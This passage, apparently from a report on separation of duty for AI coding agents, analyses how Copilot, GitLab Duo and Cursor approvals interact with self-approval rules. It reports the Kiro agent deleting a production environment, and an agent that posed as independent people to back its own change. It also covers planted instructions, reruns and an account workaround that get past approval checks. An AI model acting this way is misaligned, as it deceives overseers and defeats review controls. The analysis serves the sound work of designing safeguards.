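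Before coding agents arrived, GitHub had dealt with a similar problem with approvals. In January 2022, it added a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests, because a user could meet the approval requirement with their own automation and merge a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). GitHub left such approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Copilot's own approvals, introduced in September 2026, are off by default but can count if an administrator enables them (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

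### Kiro and the missing second approval

Attributing an agent's work to its user does not bring in a second person unless another rule requires one. A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, illustrates this.

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, reportedly caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had let it make certain changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the matter. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. They said the engineers did not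 need a second person's approval before making the changes, although such changes would normally require it.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The Financial Times had also reported an earlier outage involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

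A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent.

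In both accounts, the tool acted with the engineer's permissions, though the two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI. The label "user error" even attributes the result to the engineer. Amazon's reply does not dispute the employees' statement that nobody else had to approve the change. If that was the gap, peer review is the natural remedy.

Kiro's request for authorisation could not have replaced the missing second approval. If the tool asks the engineer who set it to work, the engineer is in the same position as Alice when she approves a payment the agent has prepared for her. The prompt might have prevented a surprise, which is useful, but only one person would have been involved. It was reasonable to treat the tool as an extension of the engineer, so its change should have required the same second approval the engineer would have needed to make it by hand.

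### Choosing the task and reading the result

The case for attributing the agent's step to the user starts with her choice of task. Alice decided that the change should be made, described it and had the agent propose it. She also stands to benefit, whether she asked for legitimate work or for a hidden payment rule or back door. If her approval counted, she could carry out the theft without an accomplice, even though a program had typed the code.

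One objection is that Alice may not have foreseen or even read what the agent wrote. Suppose she asks it to speed up a slow page, and it does so by removing a check on who may view the page. It would be odd to say that she wrote that change, whatever GitLab's equivalence implies, and unfair to treat her like a colleague who removed the check on purpose.

A user who hasn't read the code her agent wrote has a good argument that she isn't to blame for it, because blame depends on what someone knew, could have known and could control. But that doesn't qualify her to approve the code. The approval rule is meant to add a person who had no part in the proposal, and she requested it. If she approves the code unread, nobody has checked it, and if she reads it first, the only person who has checked it is the one who asked for it.

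In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, a study of who starts and who merges agents' pull requests, Chung and Hassan (2026) separate endorsement, a clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability for the code once it has been merged. A team may be accountable for code that nobody clearly approved. Similarly, a platform can refuse to count Alice's endorsement without first settling how much she would be to blame for a mistake.

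Alice's review of an agent's code is useful because it is more like reviewing a colleague's work than her own. She did not make the agent's mistakes, so she is not committed to them and may well spot them. But she is poorly placed to notice a mistake in her own request. If she misunderstood what a customer wanted, the code may faithfully carry out that misunderstanding, and she will judge the code by it. GitHub's spring 2026 arrangement sensibly lets her record her approval but does not count it, so a colleague still has to approve the code.

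The position is harder to defend when someone other than the invoking user shaped the work, because both platforms look mainly for the person who triggered it. Bob might write an issue specifying exactly how the code should behave, and Alice might only assign it to Copilot. The 2025 wording excludes Alice but lets Bob approve the work, even though the agent followed his instructions. The same gap lets the member of the finance systems team with the secret standing instruction approve payments to his own firm. Crediting the invoking user is therefore a sound reason to exclude her, but it doesn't show that everyone else is independent.

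The rule also means that Alice needs a colleague's time for every change her agent produces, even trivial ones, and a developer working alone cannot satisfy the rule at all. But wrongly excluding her only delays a change until someone else looks at it, which is less serious than wrongly counting her and letting one person complete the whole task.

### How often people approve their own agents' work

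No published study appears to have checked whether the same person requested and formally approved each agent-written pull request. Several studies measure something close, and most of them use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents in public GitHub repositories. Its detailed portion contains 33,596 pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars, so the figures describe an early period of agent use.

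In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents with 6,618 by humans. Among merged pull requests, they found that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of those by agents and 57.63% of those by humans.

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which produced about 71% of the agent pull requests in the study, submit through the developer's account. Copilot and Devin submit through a bot account. If Alice asks Copilot for a pull request and then merges it, the submitting and merging accounts differ even though she requested the work. The 77.51% figure therefore probably understates how often people merged work they had requested.

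Chung and Hassan conclude that authority over merging remains almost exclusively human. Among the 29,585 AIDev pull requests whose outcome they could trace, accounts they classified as agents carried out only 54 merges (0.24% of all merges), and a human had reviewed the change first in 33 of those. But their categories distinguish only humans from agents, so Alice merging her own agent's work counts as a human merge, just as Bob merging it would.

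A requester can also merge a pull request without formally approving it. Russo reports that only 24.2% of the agent pull requests received any formal review, so at most 24.2% could have had a formal approval. Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that, in the same dataset, 61.38% had no recorded review activity and 15.9% had visible human participation. Most requesters who merged their agents' work evidently did so without a formal approval, their own or anyone else's. Many repositories may not have required one.

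The most informative data come from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026 and recorded who took part in each review discussion. Averaged across projects, the results were:

| Humans in the review discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
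|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author (for agents, the invoking user) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures show that agents' work gets either much less independent review than people's or considerably more, depending on whether the agent is treated as a tool or as an author, as Agarwal and colleagues also point out. If the agent is a tool, its work is attributed to its user, so the second row is self-review, and someone independent took part in 25.4% of agent pull requests, against 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is the author, its user counts as a second person, and the figure for agents rises to 65.5%.

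On the arguments above, the lower figure is the relevant one for separation of duty, but it measures participation, and someone who joins a discussion may never approve anything. During the study, the share of agent pull requests merged with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human work. Review by someone other than the invoking user grew much less.

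Public repositories often have no approval rule to enforce, but Manji's study describes a company that had one. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London start-up, where he directs many coding agents, mostly through his own GitHub account. In the first ten weeks or so, before the team worked under the rule, 264 of 391 merges had no prior approval from anyone but the author. From 3 October 2026 the platform enforced approval by a different account, and all 263 merges into the main code over the next two weeks had it.

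In 185 of those 263 cases, Manji's agents had opened the pull request through his account and an engineer's account approved it. Because the platform attributed the agents' work to Manji, it would not accept his approval, so the work had to go to an engineer, as the rule is meant to ensure.

In another 71 merges, the pull requests came from the engineers' accounts, and the only valid approval came from Manji's account, where an agent had submitted it. Crediting each step to the invoking user gives each merge two different people, so all 71 pass the separation-of-duty check. Manji made some of the approval decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

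## When can an agent count as the second party?

In some merges at Manji's company, an agent decided whether to approve, but GitHub recorded the approval under a person's name. Since September 2026, an agent can also approve under its own name. Copilot on GitHub has a coding agent that writes pull requests and a separate reviewer that comments on them, and the reviewer can now submit approvals that count.

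The argument for counting agents is that two-party control needs a second decision that the first party does not control, and software can supply one. Alice can't log in as Copilot, and Copilot may decline to approve. She can't bribe it with a share of stolen money or call in a favour. A separate account also does much to make Copilot's contribution individually attributable, as Chen and colleagues require of an AI principal. Whether Copilot supplies a decision outside Alice's control depends on how much influence she has over it.

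### Copilot approves Alice's code

GitHub released the feature as a public preview. Every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment" of whether the pull request is ready, which has no effect on merging. Copilot does not approve pull requests by default, but once administrators turn approvals on, its approval satisfies the repository's rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's overview of the reviewer.

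Administrators at three levels share the decision:

- An enterprise, which may contain many organisations, can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
- An organisation can turn them on for all its repositories, for selected ones or for none, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- A repository's administrators can turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. They might include the documentation but leave out the code that handles payments.

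If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval and someone has to request another review.

Suppose a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot give it. Alice writes a change by hand, opens a pull request and asks Copilot for a review. Copilot comments that one function fails on empty input. She pushes a fix and requests a second review. Copilot marks its own comment as resolved, a feature introduced in GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), and then approves the change. Alice merges it. She can't get approval for harmless code and then add something else, because the extra commit would cancel the approval.

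The record lists Alice as author and Copilot as approver, so the change passes a check that compares names, and it also satisfies Type-1 and Type-2 constraints. Yet Alice is the only person who has seen the code. GitHub bills the review to her by default because she requested it, even though the review counts as Copilot's for approval.

If the repository had required two approvals, Copilot could have given one, but a colleague would still have had to give the other. A team that turns on Copilot's approvals therefore still requires a second person if it raises the required number of approvals by one. If it leaves the number at one, any change that Copilot may approve no longer needs a second person.

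Some vendors describe that result as the purpose of the feature. The *Auto-approval* documentation for cubic, another AI reviewer, presents the feature as a way to skip human review for low-risk pull requests in which the tool finds no problems. Teams can first run it in a "shadow" mode, which reports what it would have approved without approving anything. According to the *Auto-approve PRs* documentation for Greptile, a third reviewer, the tool never approves changes it rates as critical, whatever risk limit the team has set. These include changes to authentication, billing and database migrations.

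This amounts to an exemption from separation of duty, because the company decides that one person and an automated check are enough for certain changes. That is sensible for correcting the spelling in a manual, but it doesn't justify accepting the agent as the second party for a change that still needs one.

Copilot's reviews also have gaps. GitHub's overview advises users to add a human review and lists file types that Copilot does not examine, including those that specify which outside software packages a project uses. A malicious package could enter the project through such a file. Teams can guard against this by excluding these files from the paths Copilot may approve.

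### Can Copilot approve code that Copilot wrote?

If Alice asks Copilot to write the change, GitHub does not count her approval and requires one from "another reviewer". GitHub's page on reviewing Copilot's output doesn't say that this reviewer must be a person. The overview of Copilot's reviews describes approvals but doesn't say whether Copilot can approve pull requests it wrote.

Copilot reviews pull requests opened by its own coding agent. These received a more limited review until shortly before the approvals preview, when GitHub extended full automatic reviews to them. The reviewer has its own account, copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot], according to GitHub's instructions for requesting reviews. A rule that only stops an account from approving its own pull requests might therefore not stop Copilot from approving those opened by its coding agent.

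If GitHub allows these approvals, Alice could describe a change, have Copilot write and approve it, and merge it herself. The rule that discounts her own approval would then achieve little, since she could get another from a program with a click. A team that depends on the rule should test this case before turning approvals on. It could also require approval from a code owner, a named person or team responsible for particular files.

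In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, describes running into a block of this kind. The user had set up an automation to approve low-risk pull requests, but it couldn't approve those created by other Cursor automations. All the automations, including the approver, ran under one identity, cursor[bot], and GitHub does not let an account approve its own pull requests. Cursor suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account. GitHub would then record the user as the author, and cursor[bot] would still approve the pull requests.

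The workaround changes only the author's name. The same person still set up both automations, and nobody else reviews the result. GitHub was right to refuse the approval, but it did so only because the two automations shared an account. If it attributed both to the user who set them up, it would refuse with or without the workaround. The user mainly wanted to get minor documentation changes through, and an openly declared exemption would serve that purpose better than a second account name.

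Cursor evidently intends its approving agent to accept code from its own coding agent. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer reported that the approving agent was refusing such pull requests. The cause was a missing review comment, not a rule about authorship, and Cursor changed the agent so that it should approve the ones without problems.

An agent can also use extra names to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an agent the institute was testing posed as independent people to support its own code change. A human maintainer refused to approve the change.

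### The disputed Snowflake pull request

A record can also credit an AI tool with code it didn't write. In June 2026, the data company Snowflake merged a pull request with a serious flaw that let anyone with a GitHub account run commands in one of Snowflake's automated workflows by opening an issue with a specially written title. The security company Wiz found the flaw five days later with an autonomous AI tool, and Snowflake fixed it the same day.

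Wiz initially reported that an AI had written the flaw, because the merged commit listed Copilot Autofix, which suggests security fixes, as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* reports GitHub's objection that a human had written the vulnerable code and that Copilot Autofix had neither reviewed nor contributed to it. On 17 August, Wiz (2026) revised its page, which now describes Copilot as a co-author that checked the merged pull request and gave the all-clear, and says it is unclear whether AI helped write the change.

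The co-author credit came from squashing, which combines a pull request's commits into one and keeps their contributors' names. Copilot's documented contribution was a fix to a different file. The two companies still disagree about the review. They may partly be talking about different products, since Wiz's page also mentions a scan by GitHub Advanced Security, which examined the vulnerable file and did not flag the flaw.

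Even on Wiz's account, Copilot's check did not count as the second party's approval, because GitHub introduced such approvals only in September. The dispute matters for attribution because a rule barring co-authors from approving would have excluded Copilot over an unrelated fix. That may still be the right result, since GitLab's optional committer check is just as broad and a mistaken exclusion only means another review is needed.

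### GitLab's plan for Duo

GitLab is considering letting Duo, its AI reviewer, approve merge requests or formally request changes, as described in *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*. According to the plan, Duo currently only gives feedback, which developers can mark as resolved without fixing anything. Each organisation would choose whether Duo's approval could count towards the required number, was needed in addition to human approvals, or was only advisory. For regulated work, GitLab recommends the advisory setting, with human review still required.

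A request for changes from Duo would block the merge until Duo had checked the fixes or someone with sufficient permission had overridden the request, even in an organisation where Duo's approvals did not count. Letting an agent block a change but not approve one is the easiest arrangement to defend, because Alice still needs Bob's approval and the agent can only add a further obstacle. Organisations would decide which roles could override Duo, and if Alice's role were one of them, she could remove that obstacle herself.

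Giving an agent a separate account doesn't determine whose permissions it uses. GitLab discusses this in *DAP reviewer assignment*, a work item about an agent that selects reviewers for a merge request. The agent doesn't approve anything, but a company could build an approving agent the same way.

The work item originally described the existing design as running "as the author", but GitLab corrected this after checking the code. A service account carries out the action, but GitLab pairs it with a human, and both must have permission for the action to go through. That human is the merge request's author in the existing design, and whoever marked the merge request as ready for review in the proposed replacement.

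Suppose an approving agent with this kind of paired identity approves Alice's merge request. A check that compares only the performers passes, because it sees Alice and a service account. But the agent cannot act without its human partner's permission, so that person should count as a source of authority:

| Whose permission the approving agent needs | Performers | Sources of authority | Type-1 | Type-2 |
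|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, as author | Alice, service account | Alice, Alice | refused | refused |
| Bob's, because he marked the merge request ready | Alice, service account | Alice, Bob | passes | passes |
| Nobody's, because the agent uses only its own | Alice, service account | Alice, service account | passes | passes |

When the agent runs with the author's permissions, a Type-1 constraint is enough to reject the approval, because Alice is the source of authority for both steps. If Alice marks her own merge request as ready, the replacement design gives the same result. If Bob marks it, both constraints pass, although he may have clicked a button without reading the code. The replacement refuses to start for a non-human user, so every run at least has a human user. Copilot's approval of Alice's code belongs in the last row, where neither constraint helps.

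### What Alice must not be able to do

If the agent has its own permissions, the constraints no longer protect the company, and its protection depends on Alice having no control over the agent. She must not be able to instruct it, configure it, choose it, rerun it until it approves, or steer it through the text she submits. Several current products let her do at least one of these.

**Instructing.** Copilot follows instructions stored in files in the repository, such as a team's coding standards. It used to read them from the base branch, the existing code that a pull request would change. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) switched to the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, so that developers could test new instructions before merging them. Alice can therefore edit Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that it reviews. She could add a line saying that the security team has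 already checked all payment code. The line might not sway Copilot, but an independent approver should not take instructions from her at all.

The change was fairly harmless in July, when Copilot's reviews could not count as approvals, but it matters more now. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a safer design. If a pull request changes the approval policy, the agent applies the base branch's version, and it requires human review if it can't determine what that version was. GitHub administrators could protect themselves by excluding every instruction file from the paths that Copilot may approve. They would need to cover several kinds of file, since Copilot also reads some written for other companies' agents.

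On Cursor's Team plans, every team member can create and edit the approving agent, so Alice could loosen its criteria just before opening a pull request. On Enterprise plans, only administrators can edit it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an agent that reviews another agent's proposed actions. Individual users can write its policy, but their organisation's requirements take precedence.

GitHub reserves the approval settings for administrators. In a small team, Alice may well be the repository's administrator, so the organisation, rather than Alice, has to choose those settings for the separation to mean much. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that customers can manage the reviewer's settings through an API, which other software can use. An agent running with an administrator's credentials might therefore be able to change its own reviewer's settings.

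Whoever requests a Copilot review can choose a quick "Lite" review or a more thorough "Balanced" one, overriding the repository's default. Since October, scripts have also been able to make this choice for each request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub recommends Balanced for security-sensitive code, but Alice can choose Lite. If her company has installed several approving agents, she can also pick the most lenient one. The company should choose both the agent and the level of review before she opens the pull request.

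**Rerunning.** Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a refusal may turn into an approval on another attempt. If an agent wrongly approves a bad change with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

An agent that makes this mistake 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of approving the change at least once in 20 independent runs. Real runs are not fully independent, because some changes will fool the agent every time and others never will. But they still vary a great deal. When Jing repeatedly asked three language models to judge the same cases, the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

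Copilot users can manually request another review. In cubic, the author or a coding agent working on the pull request can dispute a finding that blocks approval. When a dispute removes the last such finding, cubic checks again whether to approve. Under its most permissive policy, it then approves unless another rule prevents it. Under its stricter policies, the approving agent compares the dispute with the code and can still ask for human review. A stronger safeguard would keep a refusal in place until the code changes or someone other than Alice clears it. She could still make repeated trivial changes, so the company should also limit the number of attempts.

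Alice could steer an approving agent through what she submits. The agent has to read her code, and usually the title and description of her change, and any of these could contain a false assurance or a hidden instruction. No company can prevent this completely without stopping the agent from reading what it has to judge. A company can still require the agent to treat the submission as evidence to check and never as instructions, as cubic does with replies to its findings. Copilot doesn't see replies to its comments, so Alice can't use them to influence it.

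Human reviewers don't satisfy all these conditions either. Alice can pick her most easy-going colleague, write a misleading description, and ask again after a refusal. But each attempt carries a risk for her, because the colleague may remember refusing, wonder why she is so persistent, and report her. She runs no such risk with an agent that starts afresh each time and alerts nobody, so the conditions need to be stricter for an agent than for Bob. A company could restore some of the risk by reporting every refusal to someone other than Alice.

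These conditions establish independence of control, but they do not establish independence of judgement, which means that the approver is unlikely to share the author's mistakes. Two agents built on the same model may lack independence of judgement even if different people control them.

### Splitting one system into several roles

A company might try to create the second party inside the agent system, by having one component approve the actions another proposes. Jing built such a system with four roles: a planner, a policy gate that approves or rejects actions, an executor and an auditor. In tests on 313 cases, it cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but wrongly blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. The system also used a sandbox to restrict what programs can do on the computer. Without it, 30.8% of attacks succeeded.

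These results are a good reason to divide an agent's work this way, but the division does not add a second accountable party, because whoever runs the system answers for all four components. If Alice asks for a fraudulent payment that the policy permits, the gate will let it through without a second person having considered it. The auditor may find the payment later, but a person still has to read its report.

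It makes little sense to count an agent's components as separate reviewers. According to GitHub, Copilot's Lite reviews now combine the work of several agents, yet Copilot submits a single approval. If each agent counted as a reviewer, GitHub could satisfy any approval rule by dividing the same work among more agents.

Separate components can provide independent control when separate people are responsible for them. If the security team writes the gate's policy and Alice cannot change it, the policy limits what she can do. But it checks only the features of a payment that the team thought to include, so a payment to a supplier Alice has invented may still pass.

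### When Bob hands his approval to his agent

Suppose Alice opens a pull request, the rules require Bob's approval, and Bob's agent gives it. If the agent submits the approval through Bob's account, the record names Alice and Bob. If the system also records the agent as the performer, Type-1 and Type-2 constraints are still satisfied, because nobody is recorded for both the pull request and the approval.

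How much of the control remains depends on what Bob does. He may read the agent's summary, look at the code it points to, and decide for himself, in which case he is the approver and the agent is a tool. He may instead tell the agent to approve this particular pull request if it meets certain criteria, so that he has at least considered what this change requires. Or he may leave a standing instruction to approve anything that looks sound, in which case he contributes little more than his name and permissions.

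Even a standing instruction preserves some separation between Alice and Bob, because Alice doesn't configure Bob's agent and Bob has a reason to set it up carefully, since he answers for what it approves. Sandhu, like Nash and Poland, allowed people to take over responsibility for steps that others had carried out, and Bob could similarly accept responsibility for his agent's approvals. But the company also wanted a second person who might notice something wrong, and Bob can't provide that by accepting the blame afterwards. If a review request from Alice automatically starts his agent, she can also rerun it and steer it just as she could any other approving agent.

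An agent acting under Bob's name can avoid limits that would apply under its own name. A company may bar Copilot from approving changes to its payment code, but that setting covers only Copilot's approvals. An agent using Bob's account can approve whatever Bob can, and GitHub cannot distinguish the agent's decisions from his. The company would then reject an approval from Copilot, which it had vetted, but accept one from an agent it may know nothing about.

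The company could reasonably let Bob delegate an approval to an agent wherever it would accept that agent's approval under the agent's own name, with the same limits. For every other change, the company wants another person to review it, so Bob should do so himself or pass it to a colleague who is equally independent of Alice. He could still click "approve" without reading anything, and comparing names would not detect this, but he would be breaking the rule and the company could hold him responsible.

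## When does the step belong to the operator that deployed the agent?

Some agents act without a request from any particular user. A company might schedule one to update its payment software every night, or to prepare the week's payments every Monday at six. The agent's steps would then most obviously belong to the operator, which deployed it and gave it its credentials. But the operator is usually a team or a whole company, and separation of duty applies to individuals.

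### Runs that nobody triggers

GitLab normally pairs an agent's service account with the person who triggered the flow. Scheduled automations instead run under a dedicated service account that is not paired with any person, and that account's role is the only limit on what the flow can do.

The engineering change behind this, GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, makes the service account both the owner of the run and the identity it runs under. Its developers describe the change as an experimental first version. The access token lasts an hour and doesn't identify a user, but GitLab permanently records whether a person, a system event or a schedule started the run.

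The service account is both author and committer in such a run, so GitLab's two checks on self-approval never match a human reviewer. Unless GitLab applies another rule to these runs, it doesn't bar any human from approving the result.

Suppose Dan, the finance systems team member who steers payments to his own firm, schedules an agent to update the payment software overnight and tells it to replace one supplier's bank details with his own. In the morning he approves the merge request. The record lists a service account and Dan, but he is the only person involved in the change. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, flows do not stop for human approval while they run, so nobody has to look at the change before he reviews it.

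AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes the same two patterns. An autonomous agent operates under its own service identity alone. An agent acting on a user's behalf also has its own identity, but it passes along the user's details with each request, without taking over the user's credentials. Both patterns meet AWS's goal that audit logs show unambiguously whether an agent or a human acted, but only the second gives a separation-of-duty check a person's name to compare.

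That difference creates a loophole. Alice cannot approve a merge request that she asked an agent to write. But if she may create schedules, she could schedule the agent to write the same request and then approve it herself.

When an agent runs unattended, a company could bar no one from approving its work, bar only the person who set up the run, or bar everyone who can edit the agent's instructions. GitHub bars the person who set it up. According to its *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the user who created the automation, and that user can't approve them. Anyone with write access to a repository can create an automation there and set it to run hourly, daily or weekly, or whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request.

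This is the better choice, because a schedule is a request made in advance. It also fits GitHub's design, in which an automation is private to its creator. Even the repository's administrators can't see it, so presumably only the creator can change its prompt.

Besides the prompt, the issue that triggers an automation can influence the result. Suppose Alice creates an automation that fixes newly reported bugs, and Bob opens an issue describing exactly how a payment rule should behave. Copilot writes the change and GitHub credits it to Alice, so Bob can approve code he specified. Alice may not even know the run took place. By default, GitHub ignores events from people without write access, to stop outsiders from steering Copilot with planted instructions, but this doesn't exclude Bob, who is a colleague with write access.

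Automations are private and are not stored in the repository, so colleagues can't review one before it runs or look up its earlier versions. They can read the prompt in each session's record, and anyone approving the result should do so.

### Five layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues describe layers that run from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tools. The human layer, which a scheduled run lacks, is the source of legitimate authority. Every later action should be traceable to a person in that layer and stay within what that person delegated.

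If Alice asks for a payment, the layers are Alice, the finance systems team, the agent, perhaps a sub-agent that reads invoices, and the payment system. In the Monday morning run, which has no obvious requester, whoever wrote the schedule can fill the top layer, because the definition covers anyone whose request or role initiates the work. On this account, an investigator who has traced a step to the operator still has to identify the person who initiated the work.

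The account also uses two graphs to separate questions that a single chain of names combines. The first records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The second records where the content that influenced the agent came from, such as standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool output. The sources of authority that Wang and colleagues compare belong in the first graph, while instructing parties, whom their model leaves out, belong in the second. Dan's secret instruction would appear in the second graph, as would an invoice with an embedded instruction for the agent to pay a different account. Tools appear in both graphs. For example, the agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and the text in that inbox may steer the agent.

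Surapani and colleagues say that their notation is for comparing mechanisms and is "not formal semantics". It does not specify which layers must differ between preparing a payment and approving it. If all five had to differ, every payment would need a second operator and a second payment system, but if only one had to differ, Alice could pass by using two agents. They also define the operator layer as an organisation, so Dan and his honest colleagues count as the same operator.

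### Three ways to lose the person behind an agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, treats identifying the agent at fault and identifying the principal behind it as separate problems. Identifying the principal, or principal attribution, can fail in three ways even when the log shows which agent acted. Each of these failures would defeat a separation-of-duty check in the accounts department.

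Suppose an invoice agent, a reconciliation agent and a contractor's script share the account "payments-agent". A £9,000 payment reaches Bob for approval under that name. If Bob configured one of the three, he may be approving his own program's work, and neither he nor the payment system can check. AWS lists sharing one account among several agents as a practice to avoid.

Alice and Bob might instead share one agent without recording who requested each task. Both ask it to prepare payments on Monday, and the log lists forty payments by "payments-agent". On Tuesday each of them approves twenty. Alice may have approved some of her own requests. The company could bar both of them from approving any of the forty payments or let both approve anything, but it can't refuse only the payments that break the rule.

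Giving the agent its own account doesn't help if the identity system doesn't link that account to a person. The log might show that "payments-agent-7", a name no other program uses, approved the £9,000. But if the engineer who set up the agent has moved to another department and nobody recorded an owner, the company can't tell who should be kept away from the other step.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioners' account of agents in regulated finance, reports that access reviews found service accounts with permissions that no role justified. The company's permission system was designed for human employees with defined job duties, not for agents with short, limited tasks. The account also reports that when one agent has another retrieve information and the result affects a credit decision, the audit trail no longer shows clearly which agent made the decision.

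Surapani and colleagues call the general problem the attribution gap. They consider a request with valid credentials but no link to a human-authorised task more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. The figure is a rough guide because, as they acknowledge, industry surveys of this kind can have selection bias.

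Under the Gradient Institute's remedy, a named owner oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour, and identifiers distinguish running copies of an agent, not just types of agent. When an agent serves several people, the company must also record who requested each task, because the owner's name doesn't show whether Alice or Bob asked for a payment.

### Why a named owner is not enough

A company can settle accountability in advance by naming an owner, who then has to explain what the agent did and put it right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests attaching accountability to roles such as system owner or approval authority, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This is sensible because harm can arise from many steps that are each reasonable, taken by several agents.

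Independence can't be assigned in advance in the same way, because it depends on who influenced each step of a particular payment. Suppose Erin, the head of finance systems, is the agent's named owner. She is responsible for the Monday payments even though she may never have touched them. The company has good reason to stop her from approving them, since she can change the agent and would like it to look reliable. But if the check excludes only the named owner, Dan can still approve the payments that his instruction redirected.

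Tracing the step further up, to the employer, makes matters worse. The company may well be answerable to outsiders for everything its staff and software do, but that is a question of liability. Suppose the check credits every step to the employer. Then Alice's preparation and Bob's approval both belong to the company, and the test becomes

company ≠ company,

which always fails. The system would refuse every payment, including honest ones that two people had examined. If the check instead credits the company only with the agent's steps, and people with their own, the test becomes

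company ≠ Alice,

which always passes. In both versions the result no longer depends on what anybody did.

Crediting the finance systems team has the same defect on a smaller scale. Dan belongs to the team and wrote the instruction, but "Finance systems team" and "Dan" are different names. The check has to replace the team's name with a list of people before it compares names.

The team's name is enough in one arrangement. If finance systems runs the agent that prepares payments, only the accounts department can approve them, and nobody in accounts can configure or instruct the agent, then no member of either group can both prepare and approve a payment. This is static separation, with the agent's operator as one of the parties. It fails if someone like Dan can approve payments or someone like Alice can tell the agent what to pay.

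### The people who can change the agent

Companies used programs with their own accounts long before AI agents. One example is robotic process automation, which repeats routine clerical steps. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed beforehand. Sandhu's 1990 proposal to forbid any one programmer from modifying all the programs used to process a cheque suited such programs, because only the few people who could change the code could change the behaviour.

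Someone can also alter an agent's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, connecting a new tool, adding a document that it consults or switching the model. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to payments without anyone deploying new code, and a tool's provider can change the description of the tool that the agent relies on.

GitLab has documented one such route in *Security considerations for flow execution*. A project can include a configuration file with commands that run before each flow starts, and GitLab warns that these commands run with the credentials of whoever triggers the flow, not those of whoever wrote the file. So Dan can edit the file, and if Alice triggers a flow the next day, his commands will run under her identity. GitLab credits the merge request to Alice, so the author check doesn't stop Dan from approving it.

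GitLab recommends protecting the main branch from direct changes and requiring approval from named code owners for any change to the file. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, flows read the file only from that branch, so an edit has no effect until someone merges it. These measures make it likely that a second person will look at Dan's commands, but they don't stop Dan from approving what the agent later produces.

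The company could exclude everyone who is able to edit the agent's configuration. This is simple and needs no history, but in a small team it may exclude every qualified reviewer. It could instead exclude only those who did edit it. Let *E*(s) be the set of people who wrote the instructions and settings in force when the agent carried out step s. If the agent prepares a payment, the extra condition is

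approver ∉ *E*(prepare).

If agents carry out both steps, nobody should have shaped both:

*E*(prepare) ∩ *E*(approve) = ∅.

The second condition extends Sandhu's rule about programmers to everything that determines what an agent does. It rules out any payment that one agent both prepares and approves under the same instructions, even if Alice requested the preparation and Bob the approval. That seems right, because Dan could have arranged both steps by himself.

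The choice between the two exclusions is like the older choice between static and dynamic separation. Like dynamic separation, the narrower exclusion depends on a complete history. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a design for agents' accounts, requires the audit trail to record which agent made each change and when. To exclude Dan, the company also needs to know which version of the instructions the agent was following and who wrote that version.

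It makes sense to combine the narrower exclusion with a second person's approval of every change to the agent. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, has such a rule in its "governed" mode. For any version *v* written by α(*v*), whoever publishes it must satisfy

publisher ≠ α(*v*).

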